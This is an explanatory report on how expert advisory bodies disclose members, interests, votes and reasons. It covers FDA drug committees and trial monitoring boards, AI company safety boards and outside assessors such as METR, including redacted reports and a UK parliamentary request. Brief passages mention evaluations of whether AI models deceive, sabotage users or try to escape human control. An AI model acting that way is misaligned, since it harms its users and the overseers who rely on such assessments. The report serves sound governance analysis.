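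The UN panel gains expertise by letting company employees join, which makes recusal more important. Joëlle Barral, who leads work on AI research and healthcare at Google DeepMind, could be very useful for a chapter on medicine, but her employer would be a good reason for her to stay out of a brief about OpenAI, a competitor of Google. If the UN published who worked on each brief and who withdrew, readers could check whether members with conflicts had taken part.

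The EU considers conflicts of interest when it assigns panel members to tasks, but recusal could make it harder for the panel to issue an alert. An alert needs a majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. If ten of the 60 members withdrew because of their interests, 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%, would have to vote in favor. Withdrawing would then have the same effect as voting no, even though recusal is meant to keep members with an interest from influencing the outcome.

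## US drug advisory committees and trial monitoring boards

The UN and EU panels are too new for anyone to know whether their members' ties affect their judgement. Researchers have better evidence about the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. These committees name their members, disclose many of the members' financial interests and vote in public, so researchers can compare the interests with the votes.

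### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The committees are open mainly because of a 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It covers most groups that federal agencies set up or use to get advice from outsiders, but not groups of federal officials such as the HHS virus reviewers.

Every committee needs a charter that defines its mission, duties and general operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, copies go to the head of the agency, the relevant committees of Congress, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress. The agency must announce each meeting in advance in the Federal Register. Under the Act's text on govinfo, the government's website for official documents, interested people may attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. They may also inspect the committee's minutes, drafts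 and working papers, except anything the government can withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

The exceptions are fairly broad. The law exempts the CIA and the Federal Reserve, and the President can waive public notice for national security reasons. An agency can also close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or someone's privacy, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. A classified panel of outside AI experts could usually work under these rules. The public would know that the panel existed and what its job was, but not what its members discussed.

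*Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an official overview by ACUS, notes that the Act has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own. Most FDA advisers, however, count as special government employees, and a criminal law bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. The Act also makes committees "advisory only" and leaves decisions to the responsible official, according to the text published by the Commerce Department (2024).

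### The committee that voted against aducanumab

In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials with the same design. Patients on a high dose declined somewhat more slowly than patients on a placebo in one trial but not in the other.

The FDA chooses the roster for each meeting. Standing members serve for up to four years, usually after a public call for nominations, and the agency can add temporary members with expertise in the disease under discussion. Some committees also have an industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

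Before a meeting, each voting member fills in a confidential form about investments, grants, contracts and jobs linked to the topic, including any held by a spouse or dependent child. If FDA staff find a conflict, they can recuse the member, or grant a waiver if they need the member's expertise. The FDA must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes an adviser who took part in a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain while owning $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

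Waivers like this are uncommon. GAO examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers held between 2018 and 2025, for which the FDA issued 496 invitations to members. There were 15 recusals and one waiver.

The rules excluded the neurologist David Knopman, who had helped to run one of the aducanumab trials, from the advisory committee's review of the drug. He had also argued in a journal that the trials failed to show that the drug worked. Someone who knew only about his tie to the trial might have expected him to favour the drug.

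The FDA normally posts briefing papers at least two business days before a meeting. This time it issued a joint document with Biogen that was very favourable to the drug. But the FDA's own statistician disagreed, and the agency attached the statistician's review to the papers, so the committee and the public could see that its staff were divided.

Patients and campaigners can then speak at a public hearing. The FDA encourages them to disclose their financial interests but doesn't require it. At the 17 meetings GAO studied, speakers disclosed whether they had such interests in 109 of 137 presentations. Most reported no relevant interest, but the drug's maker had paid for some speakers' travel.

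Committee members vote at the same time so that nobody can follow an earlier speaker, then state their votes and reasons for the record. When the FDA asked whether the positive trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It relied on evidence that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee whether that was a good enough reason for approval. Three advisers, including Knopman, resigned.

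The FDA didn't have to follow the vote, but doctors and insurers could read why ten experts doubted the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Medicare did its own assessment, so the vote may not have caused either decision. But if the committee had advised in private, outsiders might never have known that the FDA had gone against its advice.

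The FDA approved a drug over an advisory committee's objection about once a year between 2010 and 2021, according to research by Joseph Daval described in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. Under the reasoning in *Bennett v. Spear*, the committees' votes are advisory in practice, because the agency can ignore them and sometimes does.

### Whether advisers with financial ties vote differently

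Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied the transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one adviser declared a financial interest. Recusals occurred in only about 1% of members' appearances. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

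Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. In 34 of these the vote was unanimous, so it could not be used to test whether advisers with ties to an affected company voted differently, and in others nobody had such a tie. The main comparison therefore rests on 23 meetings. Advisers with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as advisers without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). For example, if 60% of the advisers without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would have.

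Advisers with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, although approval would presumably hurt the competitor. For ties to the drug's own maker, the ratio was 0.74, but with only 11 meetings the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry.

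They also recounted the votes without the advisers who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and did not change at four. The majority never changed sides, which is reassuring, but 43 meetings are too few to rule out an occasional reversal. If the meetings were a random sample, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as about 7%.

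The study did not cover a 2005 meeting on three painkillers. At that meeting, advisers who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the advisers who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market rather than keeping them on sale.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, which made it possible to distinguish between kinds of financial ties.

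| Adviser's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with an adviser without ties | Yes votes if advisers without ties split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) | 1.49 times | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times, which could easily be chance | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

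Neither study shows that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already believe in its drug, in which case they would have voted for it without being paid. This may not matter much to the FDA, since an adviser who has already made up their mind is also a poor choice, but it matters for predicting what would happen if the payments stopped.

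The studies were possible only because the FDA makes both members' votes and their interests public. The EU's AI panel and the credit default swap committees each have to publish only one of the two, so nobody could repeat this research on them using public records.

### Disclosing ties or excluding members

In January 2002 the FDA began requiring more detailed disclosure at meetings about specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that advisers then disclosed the type and value of their interests in at least 94% of cases. But recusals hardly changed, which counts against the idea that publishing declarations makes a body exclude more people, although the study had only one year of data from before the change. The new rules also didn't require advisers to name competitors they had ties with, and the share of these ties for which they named the company fell from 54% to 1%.

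Disclosure therefore helps outsiders detect bias, but these results give little reason to think it removes bias. Excluding a biased adviser removes a biased vote but risks losing an expert. One meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. But in seven of the 16 committees in the study, at most 20% of advisers had ties, so the FDA could often find experts without ties. Lurie and colleagues wanted advisers with large interests to be excluded and small interests to be published several days before the meeting.

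Pham-Kanter's results support a rule based on the kind of tie as well as its size. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, warning that a simple count would exclude good advisers along with bad ones. An agency could exclude people who advise only the sponsor and let those who have worked for several competing companies take part after disclosing those ties. A similar rule for AI would treat a consultant to one developer more strictly than a consultant to five.

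The FDA would need to publish its criteria to apply such a rule consistently, but it doesn't currently publish them. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts, which included a ten-step procedure, and it had not replaced that guidance by March 2026, according to GAO. The public can therefore see that the FDA gave an adviser a waiver but can't check whether it would have treated another adviser the same way. The health department agreed with GAO that the FDA should publish its method.

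The forms also miss some indirect ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026), Kanter (who earlier published as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz examined 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether representatives with such ties voted differently.

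The representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting, and no rule requires anyone to tell the public who funds them. The FDA may know about some of the ties, because it can authorise an adviser to take part despite an apparent lack of impartiality. It has never published these authorisations, and FDA officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them.

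### Fewer meetings and more rejection letters

The FDA's use of advisory committees was declining long before the current administration. The share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The agency held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*).

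George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs because he didn't think they were needed (KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). An unnamed FDA official later called the committees costly and slow and said that their members "do not do their homework". Preparing for a meeting is expensive. Sydnexis, which makes an eye drug, told Lawrence that it had spent millions on one before the FDA cancelled it, but the company had still wanted the meeting to go ahead.

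Commissioner Marty Makary also announced in April 2025 that the FDA would remove industry representatives from committees where the law allowed it. These representatives can still speak at meetings and never had a vote, so the change made the committees look more independent without affecting voting members' financial ties.

A less visible change may matter more. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. A financial disclosure would not show that officials had chosen someone for their politics. The FDA has also held public "expert panels", which its officials consider exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Daval and a colleague argue that a court might disagree, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They also point out that the law requires the FDA to hold regular advisory meetings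 on new drugs.

The FDA's advisory committees resumed meetings on drug applications on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). In September the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and started a national campaign to recruit members.

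While it was cutting back on meetings, the FDA began to publish more of its own reasons. When it decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters. Most were already public, and all concerned drugs it had since approved (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). In September it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, which the public had never been able to read before (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*).

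Companies previously described their own rejections and left out much of the FDA's reasoning. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. This is some of the best evidence that a body should publish its own reasons instead of leaving the losing party to summarise them.

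But publication depends on whoever runs the agency. In April 2026 the FDA stopped releasing new letters after lawyers for an unnamed drug company petitioned it. The agency confirmed the pause in July and resumed days later. One industry lawyer argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations (RAPS's *Expert*). Removing confidential details also takes up staff time. The releases appeared to have stopped again by 12 November (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), but by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters from that month (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

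In one of these letters, the FDA rejected a muscular dystrophy treatment from Capricor for the second time. It had cancelled a committee meeting on the treatment in 2025, before the first rejection. Anyone can now read the FDA's objections, but independent experts did not get to question the agency and the company in public before it decided. Unlike the aducanumab papers, which showed disagreement among FDA staff, a letter gives only the agency's position.

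### Boards that see a trial's results early

Drug trials also use data monitoring boards, which work in almost the opposite way to advisory committees. A board is a small group, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, that checks the results while a trial is still running. In most large trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the drug. The board can see the results for each group and may recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harmful, clearly effective or very unlikely to work.

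| Item | FDA advisory committee | Trial monitoring board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Public before the meeting | Known to the sponsor; often named when the results appear |
| Criteria | The legal standard for approval, with specific questions for the meeting | Stopping rules written before the board sees any results |
| Evidence | Briefing papers without trade secrets | Results for each group, seen only by the board and its statisticians during the trial |
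| Discussion | Public, with a transcript | Closed, with minutes that the sponsor can read after the trial |
| Outcome | Each member's vote and reasons | A recommendation to the sponsor, often just to continue |

Interim results stay secret because they can mislead and because knowing them can ruin the rest of the trial. In 2015 the company Orexigen revealed early results from a trial of whether its weight-loss drug was safe for the heart. The trial had recorded a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths it needed for its final analysis, and the split of 35 in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group looked like a remarkable benefit. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so between the two counts the drug group had more of these events than the placebo group, 55 against 43. The trial ended early after the disclosure and never gave a reliable answer.

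Repeated checks could also mislead a board. Researchers often call a drug effective if a difference as large as the one they observed would occur less than 5% of the time with a useless drug. If they apply this test halfway through and again at the end, a useless drug has about an 8% chance of passing at least once. With five equally spaced checks, the chance is about 14%. One common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, keeps the overall risk at 5% by setting the threshold at about 0.5% for the halfway check and 4.8% for the final one.

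The board's charter and the trial's protocol set these thresholds in advance. The charter also covers conflicts of interest, the timing of meetings, who may see the results and how the board will report its recommendation. The board can still use its judgement, for example if an unexpected side effect appears.

Rules fixed in advance can still be bad. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials after the monitoring board's analysis found they were unlikely to succeed. The analysis assumed that the drug would have a similar effect in both trials. Later data showed that the trials' results had diverged, and the FDA's committee had to interpret two trials that had ended early.

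Secrecy could also let a sponsor misrepresent what the board has seen, so the board needs to be able to raise concerns with someone other than the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board wrote to the company and to US health officials that the announcement might rely on outdated data. Officials made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%.

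After a trial, the sponsor can read the minutes of the board's closed sessions and the FDA can ask for them, but the public seldom sees them. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post the results publicly, along with the protocol and statistical analysis plan, normally within a year of the last data collection for the main outcome. When a board ends a trial early, the first public account may be brief. For example, BioSpace describes a prostate cancer trial that ended after an outside board found it was likely to miss both of its main goals.

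A body that tests AI models could use the same arrangement. It would record its thresholds before testing, withhold the results from the developer's sales staff and investors until it had finished, and let a regulator read the full record. It would also have to avoid a weakness of trial monitoring boards, which is that the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. Since developers keep changing their models, testing may have no natural end, so the body would need to set a publication date before it started.

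## Safety boards and outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies, like the sponsors of drug trials, choose most of the people who check their work. Some sit on boards with legal power over the company, while others are outside researchers who can examine company records and publish their findings. Google tried a board whose members it kept secret and later a council whose members it named, but neither achieved much.

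### Google's secret board and its public council

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built and that DeepMind's three founders were members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes what seems to be the same board. In Isaacson's account, Musk was a member, the board met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk thought it was worthless. Musk co-founded OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, in December 2015.

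Both accounts could be right, since a contract can give a board powers that it never uses. But for years outsiders could not tell whether the board was ready to take charge of AGI or had stopped meeting. If Google had named the members, people could at least have asked whether Musk was still on the board after helping to start a rival. To reveal that the board was inactive, Google would also have had to publish how often it met.

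DeepMind had not built AGI, so the board might have had nothing to decide even if its members had been publicly known. The secrecy therefore doesn't explain why the board did so little.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and named all eight members. The council had no power to stop a project. It was supposed to meet four times that year, and Google promised to publish a summary of its discussions.

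More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the council, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics also objected to a member who headed a drone company, and a privacy researcher withdrew from the council. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

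Google's council is the clearest case in AI of a body getting into trouble over its named members, but it is weak evidence for keeping names secret. The employees objected to Google's choice of members, and publishing the names let them object before the council had advised on anything. WHO's reviewers had recommended a probationary period to allow for this kind of objection. Google presented its list as final, so it could only ignore the protest, publicly remove a member or abandon the council.

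Declarations of interests would not have helped, because the dispute over James was about her views. The council collapsed before it gave any advice, so its case does not show whether publicly naming members makes their advice less candid or attracts more lobbying. If Google had kept the names secret, its employees might well have found out anyway and objected to the secrecy as well.

### Boards that control releases and directors

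OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The first members included Sam Altman, whose product launches the committee would review. Altman left in September, when the committee became independent of management and was led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require changes to a model, and it can stop a release even if OpenAI's published risk thresholds would allow it.

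That power is valuable because thresholds written in advance can miss a danger. But it also means outsiders can't predict the committee's decisions from the thresholds. Suppose the committee delays OpenAI's planned September launch of a model by six weeks over a security problem. If OpenAI then launches the model in November without comment, outsiders can't tell whether the committee intervened, the engineers were late or the marketing department wanted a later date. They also couldn't distinguish a committee that approves everything from one that often demands changes in private.

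Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic must tell it in advance about certain major changes to the business. The Trust has no direct say over model releases. Its trustees cannot own shares in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic.

The trust's decisions are easier to see than the committee's, because a company normally announces a new director. But the public doesn't learn whom the trustees rejected or whether they ever considered removing someone. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. Outsiders therefore could not judge how much this limited the trust's power, which would be much weaker if 60% of shareholders could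 overrule it than if 95% were needed.

Both bodies' members are publicly known, and neither body has faced protests like those against Google's council. As of late 2026, neither appears to have published a vote, a dissent or its reasons for a particular decision. OpenAI did publish some general recommendations from its committee in September 2024, such as sharing more information about safety work.

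OpenAI could publish once a year how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed and stopped, and the trust could publish the criteria it uses to choose directors. There are good reasons to keep some other information private. A committee that explained why it had stopped a model might reveal a weakness that OpenAI had not yet fixed, and trustees who discussed a director's failings in public would find it hard to recruit another.

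### The anonymous panels of Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes far more of its reasoning. It began taking cases in 2020 and decides whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Some cases have concerned AI-generated images. Meta has promised to follow the board's decisions on posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's recommendations about general policies are only advice.

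At Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of five members considers each case and drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole board must approve. The board publishes the decision with its reasons, and often with the views of members who disagreed. It names all its members on its website but doesn't reveal who sat on a panel or who dissented. In May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making it indefinite, and the published decision included the views of a minority of members.

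| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Can stop a model's release | Can choose and remove a majority of directors | Decides whether posts stay up |
| Who chooses members | The nonprofit's board, from among its directors | The existing trustees | Meta at first; later the board and its trustees |
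| Members | Public | Public | Public, but not who sat on each panel |
| Criteria | OpenAI's risk thresholds, which the committee can override | Anthropic's public mission, in general terms | Meta's rules and values, and human rights standards |
| Decisions | Seldom visible from outside | Visible when a director joins or leaves | Published with reasons |
| Dissents | Not published | Not published | Published without names |

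The Oversight Board also faced protests about its members. When Facebook announced the first 20 in May 2020, critics in several Arab countries attacked the choice of Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni Nobel Peace Prize winner, because of her past links to an Islamist party. Karman said she was the target of a bullying campaign. Facebook kept her on, and the board started work that autumn. A body can therefore survive a public dispute about a member if the company is willing to wait for it to pass.

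Anonymous panels give members some protection, since an angry politician doesn't know which five people drafted a decision. They give less protection against lobbying, because every member can vote on the draft and is worth approaching. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking recusals, so they can't tell whether a member who used to work for a party to a case helped to decide it. The board could fix this without naming the panel by listing the members who withdrew from each case.

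OpenAI's committee, which had only four members when it became independent, is too small to copy the anonymous panels, but it could copy the unattributed dissents. For example, it could report that one member would have delayed a model for more testing, which would be useful to readers even without describing the danger. With so few members, though, journalists might guess who dissented.

### What assessors may publish and companies may remove

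Outside assessors can't stop a release, so their influence depends heavily on what they can publish. For years the companies were an important channel for assessors' findings. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents about new models "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has published its own reports for some time, but companies have had a say in them. In 2025 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and let the company review the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed on a forum what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions and that the report was not intended as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

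In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. They could also leave the pilot silently. This option probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it weakens the result because readers can't know whether a company with something to hide has dropped out.

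The terms became more generous in the autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six people and uses company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

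Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team can publish its conclusions about safety without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

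Delaying a report is sensible if it describes a security hole that OpenAI needs a month to fix, but harder to justify if the report would be embarrassing in the week of a launch. An assessor could agree a maximum delay in advance and state in the report how long a delay the company requested. For example, the assessor could state that the report was ready on 1 March and published on 15 April at OpenAI's request.

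Readers also need to know when a company has removed material from a report, and METR already tells them. METR read the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users. Its review assessed the company's cuts under four headings, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were convincing. For another report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the evaluators read five passages that the public version leaves out. In that review, METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence.

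### What readers of METR's November report can check

On 5 November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace.

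METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

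The terms therefore prevented a veto but allowed Anthropic to remove most of the best evidence. The redactions may fairly be called "narrow" if each one concerned a real secret, but readers can't tell whether it did.

Readers can judge some of METR's reasoning from the published numbers, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews. METR's main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With different assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

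| METR's finding | What METR could publish | What readers have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress is about twice as fast | The benchmark estimate, its range and the fact that the team was not unanimous | Non-public evidence that led most of the team to settle on two |
| AI causes most of the increase | The estimate of 80% and some staff comments | Part of the evidence for and against other causes |
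| Anthropic's public report was more confident than its private one | Wording from the private version | The rest of the private version |

A model's score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 13 if progress were 1.3 times as fast, and by 30 if it were three times as fast. A government might decide to wait in the first case and act immediately in the second. The published benchmark analysis can't rule out either rate, and some of the evidence that might do so is redacted.

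More readers would be especially useful here because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second group might reach a different answer, which would be less likely in an audit of a company's cash.

Cotra (2026) had made a related argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thought outside groups could usefully check companies' promises, but talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute. She also thought the field can't develop safety standards if it must rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

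METR reduced the loss by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles the Vaughn index in the lawsuit over the US framework, but a judge can ask to read the records withheld in that case, and nobody has that power over METR's redacted evidence. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The arrangement still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR had access to both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

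The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This paper describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing a disagreement with the company.

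### METR's independence

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, takes no payment for its assessments. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. An evaluator that offends a company could lose some of this support.

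Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

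That criticism of the comparison with bank supervisors is fair, because supervisors work for a government and a bank can't dismiss them. It is less convincing as a prediction that METR will go easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not support the report's conclusion (METR 2026). It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It kept its original review online beside an updated one, so anyone can see what changed after Anthropic promised corrections.

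METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Friendships are hard to declare because people reasonably disagree about when a colleague becomes a friend. METR could at least report, without naming anyone, how many of the people who worked on an assessment had lived with, dated or recently worked alongside employees of the company.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, raised money in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. An assessor partly owned by a competitor might judge OpenAI too harshly, or too leniently in an effort to seem fair. Anthropic's stake may be too small to matter, but Goodfire's reports should disclose it.

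### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full METR report, including what Anthropic had removed. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

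Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight even from people who don't care about its profits. If the missing passages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the risks METR was studying arrive sooner. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. The reason should weaken as other developers discover the same methods, so Anthropic could set a date for reviewing each redaction.

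It is a reason against publication, but Byrne replied the same day that it did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence. In a letter, he wrote that MPs needed the evidence to judge the risks to the country. He also complained that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument about who should see the evidence, since Anthropic has already let METR see it under agreed terms. Anthropic might worry that MPs would leak it or could not interpret internal training data without help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic, could address both concerns by reading the redacted passages and telling the committee whether they support METR's conclusions. Byrne has asked for an answer by 11 December.

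## What publicity does to expert judgement: central bank and peer review studies

A body that shares all its evidence may still want to deliberate in private, because members might be less candid if outsiders could read what they said. Economists have tested this claim on the committee that sets US interest rates, and medical editors have tested a similar one on scientists who review papers for journals.

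### How a reputation can distort advice

Experts care what other people think of their judgement, partly because their next job may depend on it. When someone is watching, they may prepare more thoroughly, which economists call discipline. They may also conform, since an expert who agrees with the group won't be the only one who was wrong, or take an unusual position to look clever. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews theories in which experts who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, while those who know how good they are may exaggerate.

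Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between revealing what an expert did and revealing how it turned out. For example, investors can see a fund's returns without seeing its trades. In Prat's model, seeing the consequences helps, but seeing the action as well can make the expert's decisions worse.

Suppose an art fund asks advisers whether paintings are forgeries, and half of the paintings are. Half of the advisers are good, meaning they recognise every forgery but do no better than chance on genuine paintings. The rest always guess. Nobody, including the advisers, knows who is good. These are the results if they judge 80 paintings and report what they see.

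| | Forgeries judged correctly | Genuine paintings judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good advisers | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Guessers | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

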